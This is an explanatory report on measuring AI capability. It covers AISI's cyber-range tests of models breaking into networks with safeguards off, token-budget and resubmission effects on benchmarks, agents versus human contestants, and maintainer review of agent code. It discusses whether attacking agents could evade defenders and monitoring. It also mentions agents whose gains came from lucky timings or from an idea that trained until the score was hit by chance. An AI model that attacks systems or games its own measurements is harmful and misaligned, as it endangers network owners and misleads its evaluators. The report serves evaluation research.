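AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. This is sensible for measuring ability, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. But the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and limits a more permissive version to approved security users.

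A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started like an attacker with a foothold in the network. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The error makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones, where the agent also started with access. The error probably can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because all three seem to have had the same advantage.

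The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That leaves an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI says it can't quantify exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it hasn't yet tested other companies' models on it.

Zero Energy did have automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.

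### More attempts or better judgment

GPT-5.6 Sol's results count against the idea that persistence can replace skill. The model had some hacking skill and nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's short simulations of network attacks, but on Zero Energy it scored zero while Astra scored 100%.

Sol may have failed only because it was too slow. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as its successor and cost about two and a half times as much. If Sol were slower and more expensive than GPT-6 Astra by the same factors, a typical successful run would take it about five days and cost about $1,100. This is only a guess, but a determined attacker could easily spend that much time and money.

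Sol may also have been stuck. On a range with a planted route, an agent can try the techniques it knows and expect one to work eventually. Without one, those techniques may all fail, however often the agent tries them. The small Pythia models seem to have had the same trouble with competition programming.

AISI's observations of the successful models fit this second explanation better. Both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

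The amount of work still mattered. On The Last Ones, the strongest models got further the more tokens they used, and the Astra models needed many hours on Zero Energy even with better methods. But the amount of work explains little of the difference between models with the same budget, such as 16 versus 22 steps on The Last Ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra finished sooner than GPT-6 Astra, apparently without spending much more each hour. Dividing median cost by median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have needed less work, unless its price per token was much lower. It may have chosen better things to try or made fewer mistakes in trying them, but we can't tell which from the totals.

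An agent that runs experiments can look sloppy. If it tests ten hypotheses and nine are wrong, an evaluator who marks every unsuccessful step as an error would give it the same per-step accuracy as an agent that guesses ten times and is wrong nine times. But the experimenting agent has ruled out nine possibilities, while the guessing agent may have learned nothing. So Zero Energy is a good argument against scoring single steps, but a weak argument that a careless agent will succeed if it keeps going.

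According to Thesis9, one criterion for OpenAI's "Critical" risk rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. This criterion is based on the outcome, regardless of how many wrong turns the model takes. AISI says its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

### Why failure is free without defenders

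On an undefended range, a failed attempt only uses up some tokens, and the network remains just as easy to attack. On a defended range, a failed attempt might alert someone who fixes the weakness or removes the agent from the network, and the agent then loses all its earlier progress.

In an invented example, a careful agent and a sloppy agent must each get past nine obstacles, one for each milestone in The Last Ones. The careful agent gets past an obstacle in 20% of its tries and the sloppy agent in 2%, so on average they need about 45 and 450 tries to finish. With no defenders and enough tokens, both always finish, so an evaluator who counts only completions gives them the same score.

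Now suppose each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the agent caught. If s is the chance that a try succeeds and d is the chance that a failed one gives the agent away, it gets past an obstacle before anyone catches it with probability

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

The careful agent gets past each obstacle about 96% of the time, and the sloppy one about 67%. The careful agent gets past all nine obstacles 70% of the time, and the sloppy one 3%. A larger token budget would not help the sloppy agent, because it gets caught long before it runs out of tokens.

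This is why AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy only partly addresses that question. Its automated controls may have blocked some actions, but nobody was there to notice a pattern of failed ones. The result is therefore not evidence that the Astra models could stay hidden or keep their access on a live network, and GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Irregular's evasion tasks are a reason to doubt that they always could.

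*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, argues for adding active defenders to cyber ranges, partly because ranges full of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between strong models. In April, AISI announced plans to add similar defenses, including live monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

But ranges can also make retries look less useful than they are. RAND observed one model building on another model's progress on the same system, which saved it time and money. If a company only partly repairs the damage from a failed attack, the next agent may start well ahead of the first. A success rate measured from separate attempts on a fresh network would then be too low.

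## Seven benchmarks with more tokens and more submissions

Success on the cyber tasks in the last two sections can be checked more reliably than success in most work. It therefore matters whether larger budgets also help with mathematics, programming, medicine and exam questions, which AISI researchers tested in 2026. Others had been trying for years to estimate how much evaluations miss, and two early estimates differed widely.

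### Two early estimates of the elicitation gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted a common unit for improvements as different as giving a model a calculator and asking it to think step by step. They chose training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a new tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

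compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved performance at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some made the model much more expensive to run, though. Having a verifier choose the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on one mathematics benchmark but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues took all their numbers from other people's papers and don't put much confidence in any single one.

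METR (2024) found a much smaller gain in its own experiment. On 195 tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time after its initial training and 30% of the time after OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was small enough to be due to chance.

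The two results can be reconciled, because many of the techniques in the 2023 survey made up for things early models had never learned, and OpenAI had trained some of those things into GPT-4 before METR began. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once it has had competent training as an agent. More tokens wouldn't have helped either, because success had leveled off by METR's limit of 500,000. But METR's tasks didn't let an agent submit an answer, learn that it was wrong and try again.

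### The experiment

McFadyen and colleagues allowed models more tokens and more submissions. Their main experiment covered six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, on five benchmarks. In TerminalBench, models do jobs on a command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they make changes to real software projects. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects, which the models had to answer without tools. In HealthBench, the model responds to a medical conversation, and another language model grades the response against a rubric written by doctors. Earlier data from two cyber benchmarks brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

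A model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. After each answer, the model was prompted to refine it or try something different. The model was told whether each answer was correct in half of the attempts and only that it had been saved in the other half. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

The limit of 999 submissions hardly mattered, because most failed attempts ended when a separate language model judged that at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of the failures with feedback ended this way, even though the agent had been told each time that its answer was wrong. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of failures, about 39% with feedback, used up the whole token budget.

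### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their own limits with success at the budgets evaluators usually allow. Leaderboards for the two software benchmarks limit time or the number of turns, so the team worked out how many tokens their models had used when they reached those limits.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain, points | Gain per doubling, points |
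|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled. TerminalBench's gain was small mainly because its budget grew by only about a third, and its gain per doubling was larger than that of Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-Bench Pro scores barely rose by either measure, which makes sense if the models had already begun to repeat themselves.

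HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens don't help, since even 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. The model has no code to run and no test to pass, so it can't find out what its response lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that answering the questions may depend on what a model already knows, or that the grader can't detect further improvement.

The two large gains are rough estimates. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this experiment, so its 11.7-point gain is between one and two problems. The gains on both benchmarks also varied enormously between models.

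The scores have also gone out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. On a newer version of TerminalBench, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness can change a score by several points. The same page lists GPT-5.5 at 88.0% in OpenAI's test but only about 81% in Anthropic's.

### Why AISI reported a much larger gain

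AISI's summary of this research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which differs from the table because the starting points differ. AISI started from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that evaluators usually allow, while the table measures from the top of each benchmark's range. TerminalBench gives an agent between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task, which corresponds to roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro the range is 0.5 to 16 million.

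AISI's 25% figure for software tasks also seems to be a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks over a similar range of budgets, but success rose by less than 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, average success rose by 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure was calculated the same way, success on those tasks rose by 13 points, from about 53% to 66%.

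So an evaluator who sets a token limit at the high end of the usual range misses about a point on these software tasks, while one who sets it at the low end may miss more than ten. People who read the score often can't tell which limit was used. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources of results or methods for the seven benchmarks, and 42 of them didn't state a token limit.

### Is the curve still rising?

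Evaluators can check whether they stopped too early by looking at the last stretch of the capability curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare success at the full budget with success at half of it:

slope = (success at full budget − success at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing by 0.301 converts the gain from one doubling into the expected gain from ten times as many tokens. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, the slope is 1 ÷ 0.301, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. As on the cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if the slope is at least 1.

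By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, the results depended on feedback. Without it, five of the six models leveled off before 5 million tokens.

The test needs only the records of runs that the evaluator has already made, but it is easy to pass by luck. Each model made 60 attempts at FrontierMath problems under each condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget produces a slope of 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to pass.

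A flat curve is not conclusive either. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing runs, progress on one program slowed and then suddenly picked up again. The curve will also flatten if an evaluator ends every attempt that becomes repetitive, even when a different harness could have helped the agent make progress again.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks the older one couldn't, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens to finish within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it writes to solve them.

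The table shows the estimated change from the oldest of the six models to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
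| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on all but one, while efficiency improved on only three of the five. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach improved most on the harder tasks. Newer models might have looked wasteful only because they were solving harder problems, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis on tasks that all the models could solve. They found the same pattern wherever there were enough of these tasks to check, which excluded FrontierMath. These results are averages, though, and according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

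This split helps us judge a sloppy agent, because persistence can make up for low reliability much more easily than for low reach. Much of the progress between these generations was in reach, so an older model couldn't have caught up just by trying again a few times.

But the measure of reach can't distinguish a small chance of success from none. A task counts as out of reach if the model solves it fewer than twice. A model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has a 91% chance of falling short of that even with ten attempts, though it would probably solve the task if it had 50.

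*EdgeBench* (2026), which measures how much agents improve their results over two hours, also attributes progress more to skill than to effort. The improvement that the best models achieved in two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. Only some of the newer models submitted more often, but a larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best.

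### What feedback adds

Letting models submit more than once raised success on all five benchmarks. The benefit of knowing whether an answer was right varied widely.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
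| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The effect of feedback on eventual success was clear enough to rule out chance only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that writes software can run its code to see whether it works, so telling it the result adds little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, and feedback was their only outside check.

Feedback seems to have helped mainly because models kept trying after being told their answer was wrong, when they would otherwise have settled on it. It didn't lead them to the right answer in fewer submissions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, successful attempts with feedback took slightly more. Most of the gain on that benchmark took 12 or 13 submissions, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

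The 25.2 points are therefore a poor guide to what a user would get, since someone who can tell the model whether its answer to an exam question is right already has the answer. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is realistic mainly where an outside check exists, as it does for running code or formal proofs. They removed the multiple-choice questions so that the models couldn't work through the options, but a model with a dozen tries can still guess some short answers.

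### Counting any correct submission

The scoring has a similar problem even without feedback. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and on HealthBench the highest-scoring submission counted. A model could submit the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get full credit, even though a real user would probably take the first answer or the last.

McFadyen and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote. When they scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good response and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. That can only be true of the last submission, since resubmitting had raised success by 12.7 points over first submissions. The comparisons of larger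 budgets and of long and short runs came out the same under all three scoring rules, so the choice of rule affects the scores more than the conclusions.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also saw models abandon right answers. They made two smaller models reason for longer about competition mathematics. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, one of them changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. However, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points from its peak, about half a problem in a set of 60.

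Credit for extra submissions is real only to the extent that someone can pick out the correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 tasks and then choose one. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In most of the other cases, it failed to name a choice. Picking the program that passed the most examples supplied with each task would have given it 87 correct submissions.

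Across all five models, this rule selected a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where one existed. The mathematics problems had no examples to test against, and one model found the right answer to 38 of them but submitted it for only 30. Crediting any correct submission is therefore nearly fair for programming tasks with good examples, but too generous for mathematics without a checker.

HealthBench's grader is also unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues regraded some of the responses with two stronger models and found that the original grader had overrated 17% of them by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. It had underrated about as many, so the errors cancel out in an average, as they argue, but not when only the best of several scores counts. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that the grader had overrated at least one of ten responses by that much. Some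 of the gains from resubmission on HealthBench may therefore come from grading errors.

Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem. Its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, and it rejected 12% of the right ones.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how best to use a fixed number of tokens. They compared one attempt with the whole budget to ten attempts with a tenth of it each, and counted the ten as a success if any of them worked.

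| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Ten fresh starts won on every benchmark, but this comparison favors them because it assumes that someone can tell which one worked. The margins were wide only on the two benchmarks where telling is hardest. On the other three, the short attempts won only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make progress, as one would expect from the cyber tasks.

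Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three most recent of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. They seem to be better at abandoning a bad approach on their own, which is the main way a fresh start helps a weaker model.

### MirrorCode

For some tasks, even 30 million tokens is a small budget. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR, tests agents on projects of that size. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against a set of visible tests any number of times. The task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including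 some hidden from the agent.

The original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have ended that run early on the first day, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure.

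In a more typical case, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The original programs are public, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had apparently seen.

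MirrorCode suits a persistent agent very well because it offers plenty of feedback and no penalty for failing tests along the way. But Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the final program passes every test. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and still count as unsolved, because they failed a test of a rarely used command for editing dates.

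## Optimisation contests: agents and human experts over several days

A MirrorCode task is complete when the program passes every test, but many problems have no such end point. A factory schedule can usually be made a little shorter and a program a little faster, so an agent that keeps trying may keep improving its result. In 2026, researchers measured how long this improvement continues by giving four agent systems, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code, 14 open-ended problems and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

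The problems included scheduling jobs, designing neural networks and writing fast code for graphics chips. Three came from past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese site for competitive programming. The setup strongly favoured persistent agents. An agent could submit a solution at any time and learn its score, with no penalty for bad ones. Some prompts included advice to start with a brute-force solution and improve it. If an agent declared itself finished too early, the harness made it continue.

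### Turning scores into ratings

Raw scores are a poor measure of progress on such problems, because going from 1 to 2 may be trivial while going from 2.35 to 2.36 takes days. The team therefore compared solutions in pairs, recording only which was better, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

In this method, called Elo-per-token, each "player" is an agent at a certain token budget, represented by the best solution it has found so far. Claude Code after 1 million tokens might play Claude Code after 10 million on the same problem, and the better solution wins. The team then fits ratings to all the results so that

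odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 120-point lead means odds of about 2 to 1. To compare an agent with itself, the team used only pairs from different attempts, because the best solution within one attempt cannot get worse.

The ratings need a reference line. Suppose an agent learns nothing and just makes independent attempts, keeping the best. One side gets n attempts and the other gets m. If there are no ties, one of the n + m attempts is the best of all, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The side with n attempts therefore wins with probability n ÷ (n + m), which means odds of n to m. By the formula above,

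rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m)

So ten times as many attempts add 400 points, and twice as many add 120. These gains don't depend on how bad the attempts are or how much the problems differ in difficulty, whereas the gains from repeated sampling with pass-or-fail scores do. An agent that learns from its earlier submissions should gain more than this.

The ratings ignore the margin of victory, which can make small differences look large. The team also tested four Qwen3.5 models on a packing problem, with five attempts each. After 500,000 tokens, the largest model was rated 525 points above the smallest, which means its odds of beating the smallest were about 20 to 1. But with up to 50 million tokens, the best scores of all four models were between 0.67 and 0.71.

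The small model was much less consistent, with a spread of 0.184 across its five attempts, compared with 0.024 for the largest model. But someone who ran the small model five times and kept the best packing would have done almost as well as with the large one. This suggests that repeated attempts can make up for sloppiness, at least on a problem where a computer can instantly score every result.

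### When a fresh start becomes worth more

At first, the agents gained rating points faster than the reference line. Improving a program after seeing its score helped more than starting over. Later, the agents gained more slowly than the line. They could still find better solutions, but doubling the length of an attempt helped less than a second attempt from scratch would have. The team calls the budget where this change happens the scaling inflection point.

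Late in an attempt, the agent gained less from persisting than from guessing repeatedly. A capability curve can therefore still be rising after continuing has become a bad use of tokens.

The team suspects that an agent commits to an approach early and then has trouble abandoning it. Suppose the scores from one approach follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 1,000 tries will score about 66.5, and the best of 10,000 only about 67.7. An agent that happened to start with an approach averaging 65 would typically pass 67.7 within about a dozen tries. The team proved that, in a simple model of this kind, making one of two very long attempts ten times longer leaves its chance of winning close to one half.

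This is only a hypothesis, but it fits AISI's observation that older models wasted large budgets on wrong approaches. More feedback may not be enough to move a stuck agent to a better approach. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models choose one kind of help after their code had failed. Three of the four frontier models chose test results at least 95% of the time, and gained less than they would have by choosing at random.

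Progress also slowed with a more mechanical form of trial and error. AdaEvolve, a program that keeps a population of solutions and has a model alter them, led Kimi Code by more than 300 points early on. Kimi Code caught up after about a million tokens, not counting text it had reread.

*EdgeBench* found a similar slowdown on a much larger set of 134 tasks. Average progress followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time and eventually leveled off. The curve was regular enough to forecast later performance from the early part of a run, so evaluators could skip some very long tests.

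### One attempt, three or ten

If long attempts become inefficient, stopping them and starting again should help. The team tested this on a problem where the agent writes a program to pack 100 to 10,000 small shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Kimi Code, running the model Kimi K2.7, reached its inflection point at about 38 million tokens.

With 100 million tokens in total, three attempts of 33 million each beat one long attempt by 264 points (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and ten short attempts by 355 points (about 7.7 to 1). The short attempts ended while the agent was still improving quickly, and the long one continued well past the point where a fresh start would have been better.

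The 264-point estimate is probably a little too high. Even if the long attempt had found nothing new after its first 33 million tokens, the odds of three attempts beating it should be only 3 to 1, which is equivalent to 191 points. The team's 90% interval runs from 135 to 412 points, so luck can easily explain the difference.

The rule for choosing the number of attempts is also less reliable than it looks. It divides the total budget by the inflection point, which gives 2.6 here. The published formula rounds this down to two attempts, but the team reports the formula's prediction as three. On a second problem, which involved balancing the load between processors, results were about equally good with one, two or three attempts.

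The rule would be hard to use in practice anyway. The inflection point for the packing problem didn't match that of the wider benchmark it came from, so a user would have to measure it for each new problem, which could easily use more resources than the rule saves. The best attempt length clearly varies, since ten short attempts did worst here but beat one long attempt on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks.

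### People kept improving

AtCoder records the time and score of every submission, so the team could draw the same curves for people. They used the top 50 finishers in each of seven contests lasting 10 to 14 days. The human curves bent the other way, with each doubling of the time bringing a larger gain than the last. Independent guesses would have brought the same gain with each doubling.

To compare agents directly with people, the team recreated a contest from 2022, before modern coding agents. Contestants had to write a program that draws rectangles on a grid of dots to earn as many points as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it for up to 72 hours. They improved quickly and then leveled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook both.

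An evaluator who stopped this contest after a few hours would have concluded that the agents were better than the best human contestants. Stopping early would have made the agents look stronger relative to experts because the experts had more left to gain. On the cyber tasks, stopping early instead made agents look weaker than they were.

Three other contests had curves with similar shapes, but effort is plotted in tokens for the agents and in hours for the people, so the plots can't show how long the people needed to catch up.

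The human curves probably look somewhat better than they should. The team chose people by their final rank, so anyone who had a brilliant idea in the last few days was more likely to be included. The team didn't filter the agents' attempts this way. People can also work on a program for days before they submit it, so some of their late progress may have happened earlier. Some of the seven contests are recent enough that contestants may have used AI. That objection doesn't apply to the 2022 contest, but that contest consists of a single problem.

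### The finals of 2025 and 2026

Live contests have followed a similar pattern, though the agents have become much harder to overtake. In AtCoder's 2025 world final for optimization problems, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak passed it.

The 2026 final lasted two days, and the organizers chose a problem designed to favor people, but OpenAI's system won easily. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. If so, the result is consistent with the 2022 contest, where people also needed days.

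The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes OpenAI's system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that lets it use more computing power. GPT-6 Astra and its successor have come out since, so the point where people overtake agents may have moved again.

The rules partly favored persistence. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists no penalty for resubmitting except a five-minute wait. However, AtCoder based the final ranking on the last valid submission, which it tested on new inputs, so a program that had only been lucky on the earlier ones would lose its advantage.

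AtCoder is considering separate divisions in its long contests for people who use AI and people who don't. Its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) explains that AI services can now improve a solution on their own for long periods, and that expensive subscriptions may buy more trials. Sakana AI reports that its agent won an earlier AtCoder contest against 804 people with only $1,300 of computing power.

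### Comparing agents and people by cost

Hours and tokens are awkward units for comparing people with agents, so METR (2026) used dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started its agents from a record of about 86 seconds and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. It estimated, partly from interviews with two leading contestants, that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor.

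Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, far below what METR was willing to spend. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

Failed tries were expensive here, unlike failed submissions in the other experiments. Running the experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its setup was inefficient. Some of the apparent progress was also due to chance, because training times vary slightly from run to run and an agent that measures enough variants will eventually get a lucky time. When METR reran the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the programs were no faster than the starting point, although both models had seemed to make progress.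 The same problem could inflate any score that keeps the best result so far, including some of the Elo ratings, since five of the 14 problems involved the speed of code on graphics chips.

Even if an agent can beat a person for $1,000, running it twice would not necessarily double the gain. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. A second run mostly finds the same apples, while a person can reach higher ones. This is consistent with the benefit of fresh starts on the packing problem, which came from choosing the best of three results, not from adding three improvements together.

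GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have rejected other ideas as too brittle, including one that kept training until the model happened to hit the required score.

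## Software that passes its tests but is not ready to use

The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun would have rejected some changes that worked, as maintainers of ordinary software projects routinely do. A maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and either merges it into the project or asks for improvements. Code that works can still be hard to read, lack tests or duplicate existing code, which makes it harder for the next person to change. Most programming benchmarks check only whether the code passes a set of tests, so an agent that writes sloppy code may look more useful than it is.

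### Eighteen tasks and two scores

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares the two ways of scoring. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, a JavaScript library and a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR then ran the agent's code through tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent hadn't seen these tests, and it passed them in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

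METR staff also read 15 of the solutions, each to a different task, and judged that all of them needed much more work before a maintainer could merge them.

| Defect | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
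| Other problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these five defects. In every row except the first, solutions that passed the tests were hardly better than those that failed, though each passing solution counts for 25 points in the last column.

One of the four passing solutions didn't do its job properly, and the tests missed the fault, as tests often did in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments. The other three apparently worked but weren't finished. Better tests would catch the fault, but no test of a program's behavior would reveal missing documentation.

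Neither 38% nor 0% describes the agent's usefulness well. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution ready to merge, about a third of the average time the tasks had taken from scratch. The average for all 15 solutions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. Even a failed attempt may therefore have saved some time, if the person repairing it could understand the code quickly. These estimates are very rough, because METR staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the maintainers' solutions.

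Rerunning the agent would probably not have helped much, because all four passing solutions lacked adequate tests and a fifth probably would have lacked them too. The agent needed someone to tell it what was missing. METR suggests that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might solve part of the problem. It also notes that both projects have hundreds of contributors and therefore very strict standards, unlike many other projects.

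### What maintainers would merge

The first study relied on METR's own staff and only 15 solutions. For a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which solutions came from people.

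The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so standards evidently vary between maintainers or over time. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's score by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the tests alone.

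The adjustment assumes that a maintainer is as likely to reject a good AI solution for arbitrary reasons as a good human one. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The setup also favored the agents in some ways, because METR removed debugging files they had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common defect in the first study's passing solutions.

But the agents also had a serious disadvantage, because each got only one attempt. A human developer would normally revise the code after reading the reviewer's comments. The study tested only first drafts, which may be a persistent agent's weakest work. Because of this limitation, METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, only that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without more help.

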